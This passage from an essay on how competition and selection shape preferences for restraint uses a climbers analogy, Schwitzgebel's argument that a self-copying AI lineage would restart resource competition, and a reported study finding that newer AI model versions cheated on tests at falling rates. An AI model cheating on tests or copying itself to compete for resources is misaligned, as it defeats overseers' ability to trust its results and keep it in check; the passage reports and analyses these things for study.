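Competition can also eliminate a preference without changing anyone who has it. Suppose that half of a country's climbers walk and half fly, and that each season sponsors divide the available places in proportion to the summits each group reached. If walkers succeed at a rate of 0.6 and flyers at 0.99, walkers make up about 8% of climbers after five seasons and less than 1% after ten. The arithmetic is the same as in the training example, but here it changes each group's share of the population, and the walkers who lose their places may still love walking as much as before.

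Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, gives an evolutionary argument against Bostrom's picture of a world where nothing is difficult any more. Evolution requires only inherited traits that affect the number of descendants. An AI system that could copy itself and keep the design stable would start a lineage. If that lineage grew exponentially, it would eventually run into limits, since even an expanding civilization has finite energy. Beings with no interest in reproducing would still have to compete with it for resources. Schwitzgebel thinks a future without this competition would be unstable, because a single reproducing lineage would be enough to restart the competition.

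If that is right, an agent that spends much of its energy on doing things the hard way should do worse in competition than one that doesn't. This argument is strong against restraint that greatly reduces whatever the competition rewards, but weaker against a golfer who plays on Sundays or an agent that takes the long way only when little depends on it. Schwitzgebel also points out that evolution often favors cooperation, and that groups may do better if their members are loyal. Being known for refusing shortcuts can also help an agent, as it helped the climber who wanted to enter a park that admitted only committed walkers.

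What selection favors also depends on who is selecting. Ozer and colleagues found that among the 28 versions released before July 2026, newer models cheated more often than older ones from the same developer. The average version from the first half of 2026 cheated in 74% of attempts, but the average version released from July onwards cheated in 45%. Each version is a separate system, so the rate fell because new versions replaced old ones, not because any model changed. The study doesn't show why the newer versions cheated less. Developers may have begun to reward honest reports of a faulty test. If so, restraint could have spread among models without any model having to defend it, and it could disappear in the same way if developers went back to rewarding passed tests.
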